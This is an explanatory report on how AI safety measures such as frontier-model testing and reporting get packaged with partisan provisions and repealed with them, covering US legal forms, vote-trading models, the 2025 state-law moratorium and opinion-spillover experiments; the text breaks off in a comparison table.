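# How AI safety measures are packaged with partisan agendas and repealed with them

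## What bundling means and how governments undo measures

In policymaking, bundling means joining separate measures so that they pass or fail together. Legislatures routinely do this in budgets and farm bills, and governments have recently done it with rules for artificial intelligence (AI). A government may put a technical requirement, such as testing powerful models for dangerous abilities, in the same legal instrument as rules that divide the parties, such as those on discrimination or labor unions. When the other party takes power, it may repeal the whole instrument, including the technical requirement, whether or not anyone objected to that requirement.

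The best-known case is in the United States. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to certain frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, notes that some tasks in the new order resemble tasks in the revoked one. The new scheme is voluntary and centers on hacking abilities, so it is a counterpart to the old duty rather than a restoration of it. Still, seventeen months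 after ending a legal duty to report on frontier models, the administration was asking developers for access to them. The duty may have been revoked because of the other provisions in the order, but there are other explanations, and telling them apart requires some terms and legal background.

### Safety provisions and partisan items

In this report, a safety provision is a rule or program, such as pre-release testing or incident reporting, meant to find or limit dangerous capabilities or failures of AI systems. A partisan item is a provision whose support divides mainly along party lines at the time, whatever its merits. Any provision, including a safety provision, can therefore become partisan or stop being partisan without a change to its text.

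People disagree about where safety rules end and political ones begin. Many supporters of anti-discrimination rules count them as safety rules, because a hiring system that rejects applicants for their race has failed and hurt someone. Others reserve the word "safety" for preventing physical or catastrophic harm, and regard fairness rules as a political demand on developers. Legal drafters have also combined the two. Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, and includes "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among those flaws. The Congressional Research Service's example of a bill that would require evaluation before release is the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, whose contents can't be divided into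 safety rules and political ones without taking a side in this dispute.

### Bundling in law and bundling by association

Legal bundling means putting separate provisions in one bill, order or other instrument, so that a single action can adopt or repeal them all. Order 14110 had eight guiding principles, which included safety and security, support for workers (including collective bargaining), and equity and civil rights. A single signature adopted all eight, and another later revoked them. The legislative equivalent is the omnibus bill, which combines many measures on different subjects and goes to a single vote.

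Bundling by association links provisions in people's minds through shared sponsors, vocabulary or institutions, even when they are legally separate. The AI Risk Management Framework, for example, is a separate, voluntary technical guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Yet the civil rights paragraph of Order 14110 lists it among the steps the administration would build on, between a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and an earlier order on racial equity. A later government could revoke the equity order without touching the framework, but a reader who dislikes that order now has a reason to distrust the framework too. Drafters can undo legal bundling by splitting a bill, but this does little about association.

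### How hard each legal form is to undo

The table ranks the main US legal forms from easiest to hardest to undo. The last column matters most for packages because it shows whether repealers had to undo the whole package or chose to.

| Legal form | What undoing it takes | Can the repealer remove only one part? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | One side stops taking part | Yes |
| Agency guidance | The agency writes new guidance | Yes |
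| Executive order | The president signs another order | Yes |
| Agency rule | A new rulemaking, or a resolution under the Congressional Review Act | Yes by rulemaking, no under the Act |
| Statute | A new statute, usually with 60 votes in the Senate | Yes |
| Treaty | Withdrawal on the treaty's own terms | Rarely |

Governments do not need to repeal voluntary agreements, which lapse when a party loses interest. NIST's agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not cover other frontier companies or provide for public transparency about the testing.

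Through guidance, the government tells agencies or companies how it means to apply the law, and an agency can usually rewrite its guidance without consulting the public. Under Biden, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued two memos on how agencies should use and buy AI. Trump's order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gave OMB 60 days to revise both as necessary.

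An executive order is a directive from the president to federal agencies. It stays in force after the president leaves office, but a new president can normally revoke it without consulting the other branches. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* calls such orders "less persistent" than statutes for this reason. Ben Wilhelm, an analyst at the service, quotes a counselor to George W. Bush who said in 2008 that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" one of Bush's orders. Congress can make an order last by writing its terms into law, as it did with sanctions on Russia. A president who wants to end those sanctions must now follow the procedure in the statute.

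Revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies did under it. Trump's officials had to review the actions agencies had taken under Order 14110 and identify those that conflicted with the new policy. A president can also change part of an order and keep the rest. Presidents since Gerald Ford have rewritten one another's instructions on how agencies should weigh the economic effects of new rules. Bill Clinton changed Ronald Reagan's system but kept many of its basic features, George W. Bush amended Clinton's order, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's amendments.

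An agency rule can bind companies directly. To make one, an agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and responds to them in the final version, a procedure known as notice and comment. To repeal the rule, the agency must repeat these steps and give reasons that will hold up in court.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to undo agency rules. For a limited period after an agency submits a rule, Congress can pass a resolution disapproving it, and the rule is void if the president signs the resolution. The resolution needs only a simple majority in each house, and senators cannot filibuster it, that is, use the Senate's debate rules to prevent a final vote. When an agency submits a rule near the end of a session, the period restarts in the next session, so a new Congress and president can overturn their predecessors' late rules. The Congressional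 Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) counts 43 rules overturned this way, 23 of them in the Congress of 2025–2026.

The Act is unusually risky for measures packaged together. A resolution must strike down one entire rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021) explains. Afterwards the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it, and the Act does not define that phrase. If an agency put incident reporting for AI developers and an audit for racial bias into one rule, and a new Congress disapproved the rule because of the audit, the reporting duty would be struck down too. The agency's lawyers would then have to guess whether a rule with only the reporting duty was too similar to the old one.

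Congress now also uses the Act against actions that agencies never submitted as rules, even informal guidance, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Once the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, issues an opinion that an action counts as a rule, Congress's review period begins, even if the action is years old. In April 2026 Congress and Trump used this process to end a Minnesota mining moratorium from January 2023. The Act still doesn't cover presidential actions, including executive orders.

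Only another statute or a court can undo a statute, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Few majorities are that large. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 and disagree among themselves about reforming the filibuster. A simple majority could in effect override the 60-vote rule, so the protection it gives statutes depends on the Senate's willingness to keep it.

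Budget reconciliation is the main way around the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit, and then usually combines their proposals into one omnibus bill. Senate debate on that bill is limited to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), Congress has enacted 24 such bills since 1980. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that do not change spending or revenue, or that change them only incidentally. Any senator can object to a section or a single word, and if the objection succeeds, the Senate removes only that text, unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. Requiring AI companies to report test results has very little effect on federal spending or revenue, so neither the requirement nor its repeal would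 be likely to survive an objection. It is much easier to use reconciliation to change funding that a statute provides directly.

Treaties are the hardest of these instruments to make because two thirds of the Senate must consent, and leaving one usually requires formal notice and damages diplomatic relations. Their place at the bottom of the table is still somewhat uncertain, because the US Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty and presidents have done it alone, as Jimmy Carter did with the defense treaty with Taiwan.

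### Severability

Severability is whether part of a law or executive order can remain in force when another part does not. It comes up mainly in court, after a judge has found one section unlawful, and lawmakers often add a clause to ask judges to preserve the rest. The clause does not prevent a later Congress from repealing the whole law, or a later president from revoking the whole order.

In October 2016, a federal judge in Texas blocked parts of *Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces*, a rule for federal contractors. The judge blocked the sections on disclosing labor law violations and on arbitration but let the section on clear pay statements go ahead. Congress then overturned the entire rule under the Congressional Review Act, which doesn't allow Congress to repeal only part of a rule. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* gives the date as March 27, 2017.

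A president must also accept or veto a bill as a whole, because in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a law that had let presidents cancel single provisions of a statute. Outside the Congressional Review Act, however, a government repealing a package can generally delete one item and keep the rest. If it repeals everything, it disliked the other items too, did not value them enough to separate them out, or considered the whole package tainted.

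### Five explanations for a repeal

When a safety provision disappears along with a package, at least five explanations are available:

1. Packaging. The new government objected to other items and would have kept the safety provision had it stood alone.
2. Dislike of the safety provision itself. The new government thought the testing or reporting useless or harmful.
3. General opposition to regulation, or industry lobbying. The objection was to binding duties on companies, whatever their purpose.
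4. Routine reversal. New presidents undo their predecessors' work because it is their predecessors'. An order on notices about union membership, which George H. W. Bush issued in 1992, set off reversals by Clinton in 1993, George W. Bush in 2001 and Obama in 2009, each soon after a change of party.
5. Weak legal form. The measure went because removing it cost no more than a signature.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Weak form differs from the others because it explains how a government could act so quickly, but not why it wanted to.

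Of three useful kinds of evidence, the repealers' stated reasons are the easiest to find and probably the least reliable, because politicians pick reasons to suit an audience. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025) revoked Executive Order 14110 in a package of 78 revocations. Its preamble criticizes diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but gives no reason specific to AI. *Removing Barriers*, which followed three days later, calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas," which is consistent with packaging. The same section also criticizes barriers to innovation, which is consistent with opposition to regulation.

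Similar measures outside the package provide better evidence. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (Wiley Rein, 2025) noted that two other Biden orders touching on AI, one on data centers and one on cybersecurity, survived the first round of revocations. Trump revoked the data center order in July 2025 but only amended the cybersecurity order, cutting some sections and keeping others. This difference counts against indiscriminate reversal, which would have treated all of Biden's AI orders alike. It also shows that the administration could edit an order when it wanted to.

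The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination while the White House was setting up its framework for frontier models. If safety measures are repealed because they are packaged with partisan ones, we would expect an administration to oppose the partisan measure and tolerate testing when the two are separate. But an administration that opposed regulation in general would act the same way, because Colorado's law binds companies and the federal framework does not. A cleaner test would compare two binding duties, or two voluntary programs, that differ only in how partisan they are.

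The third kind of evidence is whether a government later restores parts of the package alone. If it brings back the same duty without the provisions that accompanied it, it probably did not object to the duty itself. The form in which the duty returns also matters. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, which suggests that an objection to compulsion remained after the old package was gone. Timing makes this evidence harder to interpret, since models gain new abilities every few months. A government that restores testing after a year and a half may have wanted it all along, or it may have been alarmed by a newer model.

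## Why lawmakers put safety provisions into larger packages

Most bills in Congress fail, many before any committee holds a hearing, but the political scientist Glen Krutz found in *Hitching a Ride* (2001) that Congress enacted nearly every omnibus bill he identified. A lawmaker who wants a rule on testing AI models therefore has good reason to put it in a larger bill, even if that makes the rule more likely to be repealed under the next government.

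### How vote trading builds a package

Gilbert's *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* distinguishes two ways an unpopular measure can get into a successful bill. In a logroll, groups that each lack a majority agree to vote for one another's measures. With a rider, someone with control over procedure, such as a committee chair, attaches an unpopular provision to a popular bill. The provision's opponents get nothing in return, but they vote for the bill because they want the rest of it.

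To see how a logroll works, suppose a legislature has three equal blocs. One wants pre-release testing of AI models, another wants audits for racial and other bias, and the third wants a labor rule, such as requiring employers to notify workers before automating their jobs. Each bloc gains 3 from its own item and loses 1 from each of the others.

| | Testing | Bias audits | Labor rule | Whole package |
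|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bloc | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Civil rights bloc | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Labor bloc | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |

Suppose three equal blocs each gain 3 from their own item and lose 1 from each of the other two. Each item would fail two to one in a separate vote, but the package passes unanimously because every bloc comes out 1 ahead. Casella and Macé (2020) give the general condition in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*. If each of *n* voters favors a different item, they all gain from passing everything when the benefit of a voter's own item is more than *n* − 1 times the loss from each of the others. The example meets this condition because 3 is more than 2 × 1. With a fourth bloc and item, the gain of 3 would only cancel three losses of 1, and nobody would have a reason to vote for the full package.

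However, the safety and civil rights blocs could form a majority without the labor bloc and pass only their own two items. They would gain 2 each, and the labor bloc would lose 2. Gilbert uses a similar case to show that such a deal may do more harm than good overall if the excluded group feels strongly enough. In one version, two legislators gain 35 between them and the third loses 50. The third could in principle win over one of the others by promising future votes, but there may not be time, or the third may have too little to offer. An excluded bloc also has an obvious motive to repeal the deal later.

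The blocs could instead pass three separate bills and promise to support each other on all of them. But Gilbert notes that the second bill may never reach a vote, or the bloc that got its way first may stop cooperating. Casella and Macé describe laboratory experiments in which people voted on a series of issues and could return favors. Participants approved the earlier issues more often than the later ones. A single bill removes this risk because every bloc gets its item at the same time.

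Economists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether vote trading leaves legislators better off. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, concluded that occasional trades are probably beneficial but that systematic trading can hurt everyone. In their best-known example, three legislators face six proposals. Without trading, all six pass and each legislator is 2 ahead. Then two of them swap votes to defeat two proposals, and each rises to 4 while the third falls to −4. The third makes a similar swap with one of them, and the remaining pair then does the same. Each swap benefits the two who make it but hurts the legislator left out, and by the end all six proposals have failed and everyone is at 0.

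Whoever assembles the package can also exploit it. In the AI example each bloc has a surplus of 1, so a leader could add a fourth item that left every bloc 0.9 worse off, and the package would still pass even though no bloc wanted that item or traded for it. Casella and Macé also report a result from Câmara and Eguia on leaders who can split items as well as combine them. Suppose each of three voters gains 3 from a different item and loses 2 from each of the other two, so that all three would reject the full package. A leader can cut the items in half and pair halves of different items in three bills. Each bill gives two voters a gain of 0.5 and passes, but once all three bills are law, every voter is 1 worse off.

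### How the package fails after an election

Now suppose an election changes who holds the seats, and two of the three blocs value testing at +1, bias audits at −3 and the labor rule at −1. The whole package is worth −3 to each of them, so they vote to repeal it, even though they would have kept testing in a separate vote.

This result depends mainly on assuming that repeal is all or nothing. A majority that could edit the law would delete the audits and the labor rule and end up at +1, compared with 0 from full repeal. US governments can usually make such edits, except under the Congressional Review Act. Packaging therefore explains a full repeal only if there is also some reason the new majority didn't edit the law.

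One plausible reason is that editing a law takes staff and floor time, and may require a party to defend part of a law it campaigned against. If that burden is greater than 1, the majority in the example does better by repealing everything. On this account, the safety provisions most at risk are those a new government would mildly like to keep. If the new majority had valued testing at +5, the whole package would have been worth 1 to it, and in an all-or-nothing vote it would have kept the bias audits along with testing.

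The example also assumes that a simple majority can repeal the law, which is rarely true in the Senate, and that lawmakers value each item independently of the others. If dislike of the audits pushed the new majority's view of testing from +1 to below 0, the majority would repeal testing even in a separate vote.

In the example's first legislature, only one of the three blocs supported testing, so the measure would have failed on its own. The safety bloc could either join the package and get a rule that lasted until the next election, or get no rule. The example therefore does not prove that the bloc was wrong to join.

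### Must-pass bills

Most packages combine a main measure that Congress feels it has to pass, such as the annual budget, with smaller measures. Debate concentrates on the main measure, which protects the smaller ones. In the early 1980s, for instance, House leaders wanted to fund four international development banks, an unpopular cause that had failed several times. They put the money in a budget reconciliation bill, which became law. A few years later, Ronald Reagan promised to veto a bill renewing the Small Business Administration, which he wanted to abolish. Congressional leaders moved the renewal into an omnibus bill with parts he favored, and he signed it.

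Krutz explains the practice as a bargain that benefits party leaders, ordinary members and presidents. Leaders gain control over what becomes law. Members get projects for their districts, and those in the majority also get a way to pass bills that would otherwise stall. Presidents can ask for their own proposals to be included. In exchange, members give up most of their say over the details and often don't know what those details are. Senator Robert Byrd replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity," when asked whether he knew what was in a 1998 spending package.

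Krutz analyzed 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994 to find out which ones get attached to omnibus bills. Leaders attached 511 of them, or 16 percent. For a bill that started with an even chance of attachment, opposition within Congress raised the chance by 30 percentage points, opposition from the president raised it by 39, and belonging to a policy area split among unusually many committees raised it by 36. Being well above average in prominence lowered the chance by 44 points, probably because members and presidents resent losing their say on major questions. These are the largest effects the variables could have. They would be smaller for a typical bill, which starts with a much lower chance of attachment.

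A technical AI provision fits this profile well. It usually falls under several committees, such as those on commerce, science and defense, and few voters have heard of it. Krutz's figures are old, but Reynolds and Hanson (2023) studied a version of the same practice, in which Congress passes non-spending laws inside omnibus spending bills. Krutz measured how provisions become law, so his data can't show whether attached provisions last for a shorter time than others.

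### The National AI Initiative Act

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, and few members want to explain a vote against it. In December 2020, Congress included the National AI Initiative Act as a division of that year's defense bill. The act created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which became the AI Risk Management Framework.

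Trump vetoed the defense bill for reasons unrelated to AI. He objected that it would rename military bases named after Confederates and that it left in place a law protecting online platforms from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. The dispute had put the bill's AI provisions at risk, but they became law because the bill as a whole was popular enough to survive the veto. They stayed in force under Biden and into Trump's second term.

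The package mattered much less once the bill was law. No one campaigns to repeal a whole defense act, and the AI division had its own name and its own sections of the US Code, so a later Congress could reverse the renaming of military bases without touching AI research.

Other features of the Act may matter more to its survival than the bill that carried it. It had sponsors from both parties, mostly funds and coordinates research, and puts almost no duties on companies. Gilbert observes that legislators sometimes combine measures that are each already popular just to save time, and this seems to be such a case. Because the Act could probably have passed alone, its survival is weak evidence about whether logrolls last.

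### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a much more contentious clause to a budget bill, Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill." The clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI. This was preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Because this was a reconciliation bill, Senate Republicans could pass it without any Democratic votes.

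Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that opposition gathered only after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no. The bill had passed by 215 votes to 214, so her vote could have changed the result.

The clause was vulnerable under the Byrd rule in the Senate because a flat ban on enforcing state laws has little to do with federal spending. So in June Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. The first version put a state's share of an existing $42 billion program at risk. Cruz said a later version applied only to states that took part of a new $500 million, though opponents read it more broadly. In the last draft, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cut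 the ban to five years and exempted some kinds of law. Their compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and others complained to Blackburn's office.

The opponents ranged from Bernie Sanders and union leaders on the left to Republican senators such as Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Many were defending a particular state law or power. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared for a child protection law her legislature had just passed, and pointed out that legislators would not meet again for two years. Greene called the clause a violation of states' rights. Bannon objected to leaving technology companies unregulated for a decade. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors wrote that they supported the bill but not a provision that took away their power to protect citizens.

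On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that by then everyone had realized "the votes weren't there." The clause still looks like a rider in Gilbert's sense, because the Senate rejected it once senators had to vote on it separately.

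The episode also shows the limits of the all-or-nothing assumption. The governors wanted the package without the moratorium, and Senate rules let their allies propose removing it. Congress also chose item by item in the rest of the bill, cutting clean-energy tax credits for some technologies and keeping them for others. The moratorium probably failed because of publicity. It survived in the House while few people knew about it and failed once it was widely known, as we would expect from Krutz's finding on prominent bills.

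The moratorium was itself a kind of bundled repeal, because one clause would have suspended state rules on model testing, hiring discrimination and child safety together, whatever Congress thought of each. Bundling hurt the sponsors here because it gave defenders of the different state laws a reason to work together. Cruz and Blackburn negotiated exemptions to try to break up that coalition.

In November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, as Congress had done with the National AI Initiative Act, but left preemption out. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December.

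A June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026) and extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks through fiscal year 2035 (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). This was closer to a logroll than the 2025 clause had been, because lawmakers who disliked preemption would get something for accepting it. One safety group thought they would get too little in return and said that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since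 December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

### What single-subject rules can and can't prevent

Critics of omnibus bills in Congress often point to the states' single-subject rules. Briffault (2019), in *The Single-Subject Rule*, counts 43 state constitutions that limit a bill to one subject in some form. New Jersey adopted the first general rule in 1844. The rules are usually meant to prevent logrolling and riders, and to let legislators and the public see what a bill contains.

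Gilbert found 8,787 cases up to 2005 that raised these rules, but challengers usually lose. In the three states where Gilbert read every case the search returned, challengers won 22 percent of the time in Nevada, 14 percent in South Carolina and 7 percent in Utah. Most courts say they will strike down a law only for a clear violation, and nobody has found a reliable definition of a "subject."

The rules work best against an item with no visible link to the rest of a bill. Minnesota's supreme court, for example, threw out a wage requirement for school construction that legislators had added to a tax relief bill. But some states exempt spending bills, where legislators are most tempted to add riders. In 2016, Ohio's supreme court let legislators put rules on privatizing prisons in the state budget, reasoning that the sales would save and raise money. Briffault points out that this reasoning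 could justify including almost anything.

A state bill combining model testing, bias audits and a labor rule would probably survive a single-subject challenge if all three parts concerned AI. Courts have accepted "education," "transportation" and "public safety" as single subjects. Kansas's supreme court upheld a law that funded schools and removed job protections from many teachers, although some legislators who wanted the funding might well have opposed the rest. Single-subject rules also don't stop blocs from trading votes across separate bills.

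Gilbert would instead have judges ask whether each part of the bill would win a majority in a separate vote if legislators kept their promises to one another. Every item in the three-bloc package would pass this test, because the blocs have agreed to support one another, but a rider like the moratorium would fail it. Briffault doubts that judges can tell an improper deal from ordinary compromise, and argues that stricter enforcement could block difficult but important laws.

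When a court finds a violation, it may strike down the whole law or remove only the offending part, depending on the state. Neither remedy prevents a later legislature from repealing an entire AI statute, including its testing provisions, because the repeal bill would have only one subject.

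## How a disliked item changes opinion of everything packaged with it

Experiments on public opinion give some reason to think that people's dislike of one part of a package can change their opinion of the other parts. In the three-bloc example, by contrast, lawmakers who disliked bias audits still valued model testing as much as before and would have kept it in a separate vote.

A disliked item can hurt a package through simple addition, where people rate the whole package lower but their opinion of its other parts stays the same. It can also cause spillover, where dislike of the item lowers their opinion of the other parts. The difference matters for repeal, because a new government that has come to think less of a package's safety testing rules may delete them even when it could easily remove only the disliked item.

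### Solution aversion and solution attraction

Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, studied how a proposed solution affects people's view of the problem. People tend to rate a problem as less serious when the solution offered conflicts with their politics (solution aversion) and as more serious when the solution fits their politics (solution attraction). Together, these tendencies can make the parties disagree about how much attention a problem deserves, as well as about what to do.

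In four experiments, Kafka and colleagues paired issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ with liberal or conservative solutions. The two sides then disagreed about how important the issues were. Both aversion to disliked solutions and attraction to liked ones contributed. The third experiment also supported a role for zero-sum beliefs, the view that one party's gains must come at the other's expense. People who think this way have a motive to play down a problem if solving it would give the other party a victory.

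Suppose Republicans and Democrats both rate the danger from advanced AI at 6 out of 10. Politicians then present anti-discrimination rules as the answer to that danger, and the Republican rating drops to 5 while the Democratic rating rises to 7. The average is still 6, so a poll reporting only the national figure would not show the change. Republicans would have less reason to support any measure against the danger, including measures that have nothing to do with discrimination.

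According to Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About*, which is based on an interview with Kafka and Campbell, few people objected to reducing childhood obesity until Michelle Obama promoted changes to school lunches. But some people may have disliked Obama more than they disliked the lunches, so the example doesn't separate the two possible causes.

### Disagreement spillovers

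In *Disagreement Spillovers*, Bonomi (2024) examined the speaker's role more closely in survey experiments with about 6,500 US adults. In the main experiment, participants first gave their views on abortion. Most then read a short argument for or against joining the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, and some versions also included a statement opposing or defending abortion. A comparison group read nothing. All participants then said whether the United States should join.

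Readers were less willing to follow a speaker's advice about joining when the speaker also took an abortion stance they rejected. Compared with the trade argument alone, adding such a stance lowered support for joining by 13 percentage points when the speaker favored joining, and raised it by 20 points when the speaker opposed joining. Pro-choice and pro-life readers both reacted this way. Adding an abortion stance that readers shared made almost no difference.

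Readers who saw the argument for joining alongside an abortion stance they rejected were 11 points less supportive of joining than people who had read nothing. But that argument was weak to begin with, and raised support by only about 2 points on its own. The argument against joining was much stronger. It lowered support by about 48 points on its own, and still lowered it by about 27 among readers who disagreed with the speaker about abortion.

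An abortion stance is also a clue to someone's party, so readers may have been reacting to the party. Bonomi found that the effect remained large among independents. In a follow-up that described the speaker as unaffiliated with any party, pro-choice readers were still 11 points less persuaded if the speaker opposed abortion, though some of them may have guessed at a party anyway. The effect disappeared when Bonomi attributed the same two passages to different speakers, and reading only the anti-abortion passage did not change views on trade. Readers seem to have been reacting to the person giving the advice rather than to the mention of abortion.

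A second experiment paired a proposal to cut income taxes and raise a sales tax (a VAT) with support for banning adoption by transgender people. Opponents of the ban became 8 points less likely to support the tax change, while supporters of the ban became no more likely to support it. Bonomi found little sign that economic disagreements affected views on moral issues, but the evidence on that is thinner. The abortion version of the test had only 131 people who disagreed with the speaker about trade, too few to rule out an effect as large as the main one.

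### Why agreement doesn't help as much as disagreement hurts

One natural explanation for Bonomi's results is that people use a speaker's moral views to judge whether to trust the speaker on other subjects. Bonomi shows that the simplest version of this idea has trouble with the lack of any gain from agreement. Let *p*(A) be a reader's confidence in the trade advice when the speaker agrees with the reader about abortion, *p*(M) the confidence when the speaker disagrees, and *p*(U) the confidence when the speaker's view is unknown. If λ is the probability that an unknown speaker agrees, then

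*p*(U) = λ*p*(A) + (1 − λ)*p*(M).

Since *p*(U) is an average of the other two, it lies between them. So if learning that the speaker disagrees lowers confidence, learning that the speaker agrees must raise it.

Bonomi asked some participants to guess whether the speaker agreed with them about abortion, and about 40 percent of those who guessed said probably not. If λ is therefore set at 0.6, a 13-point loss from disagreement should come with a gain of almost 9 points from agreement. Bonomi measured a gain of about 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4. This rough calculation treats guesses as probabilities and support as a direct measure of confidence, so it can't rule out more complicated versions of the trust explanation.

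Bonomi prefers an explanation based on group identity. Moral conflict reminds people which group they belong to, and they move away from positions that seem typical of the other group. In the model, a reader's final confidence *p* in the advice is given by

logit *p* = logit *p*(U) + η*d*,

where logit *p* is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The term η is how strongly the speaker's moral stance brings group identity to mind, and Bonomi sets it to zero unless the speaker and reader disagree. The term *d* is negative when the recommended policy seems typical of the other group. If a reader would otherwise be 70 percent confident and η*d* is −0.6, confidence falls to about 56 percent. Bonomi's experiments did not measure η or *d* separately, so they show only that the model can produce the observed pattern.

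Bonomi suggests that moral issues tend to cause spillovers, and that complicated or unfamiliar policies tend to be affected by them. If that is right, spillovers are likely to affect opinion of pre-release testing of AI models, since testing is technical and few people have firm views on it. Rules about race or gender are more likely to cause them. Splitting a bill in two might achieve little if the same senator promotes both halves, because the public would still hear about testing from someone whose other views they reject.

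### Adding other causes to climate policy

Politicians have often tried to combine climate policy with other causes. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, tested several of these combinations on 2,521 US adults in August and September 2021. They recruited equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and left party names out of the questions.

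Everyone rated the same four climate policies: a carbon tax with the revenue returned to taxpayers, research funding, tax incentives for renewable energy, and a requirement for 80 percent carbon-free electricity by 2030. One group saw these policies alone. The other four groups saw each policy paired with an item from one of these categories:

- **Social justice**, such as a commission to monitor how policies affect women and racial minorities, or a rule reserving at least a quarter of infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or minorities.
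- **Economic redistribution**, such as higher taxes on households making over $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option, or support for unionized clean energy jobs.
- **Infrastructure**, meaning better roads, bridges and rail.
- **A pause on new regulations** from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Participants answered on a four-point scale, which Marshall and colleagues converted to run from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). None of the additions raised average support. Adding social justice lowered it by 0.05 and adding the EPA pause lowered it by 0.08, while redistribution and infrastructure made no significant difference. A drop of 0.05 is modest, equivalent to about one person in seven moving down one step, for example from "slightly support" to "slightly oppose."

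Most of the lost support came from the side that would be expected to dislike the added item. Adding social justice lowered support by 0.09 among self-described conservatives and somewhat conservative people, and did not significantly raise it among liberals. Adding the EPA pause lowered support by about 0.12 among liberals. It did not win over conservatives, and somewhat conservative people liked the package less than the climate policies alone. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the parts of a package they dislike than to the parts they like.

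The gap in support between liberals and conservatives was 0.27 for the climate policies alone and 0.35 with social justice added, though the increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). With the EPA pause, the gap shrank to 0.13, almost entirely because liberals became less supportive. A narrower gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a policy has gained support.

This experiment is closer to a real bill than Bonomi's, but it is weaker evidence of spillover because participants rated each pair as a unit. Marshall and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought of the added items alone. A conservative whose opinion of clean energy research had not changed could still have given the pair a lower score by adding in their dislike of the contracting rule.

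### An experiment in which bundling helped

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They gave 2,476 Americans descriptions of climate packages built from 40 possible policies, and varied the contents at random to estimate how much each policy raised or lowered support for a package.

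Participants chose between two packages at a time. In Good Authority's *Protesters want justice*, the same researchers reported that economic items, such as guaranteed employment, union jobs in clean energy, and retraining for oil, gas and coal workers, raised support for a package by 12 percentage points on average. Social items such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage raised it by 11 points. The economic items appealed more to Democrats but did not lower support among Republicans. Government-run health insurance and free college raised overall support but lowered it among Republicans.

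The table compares these experiments with the two on spillover.

| Experiment | What was combined | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
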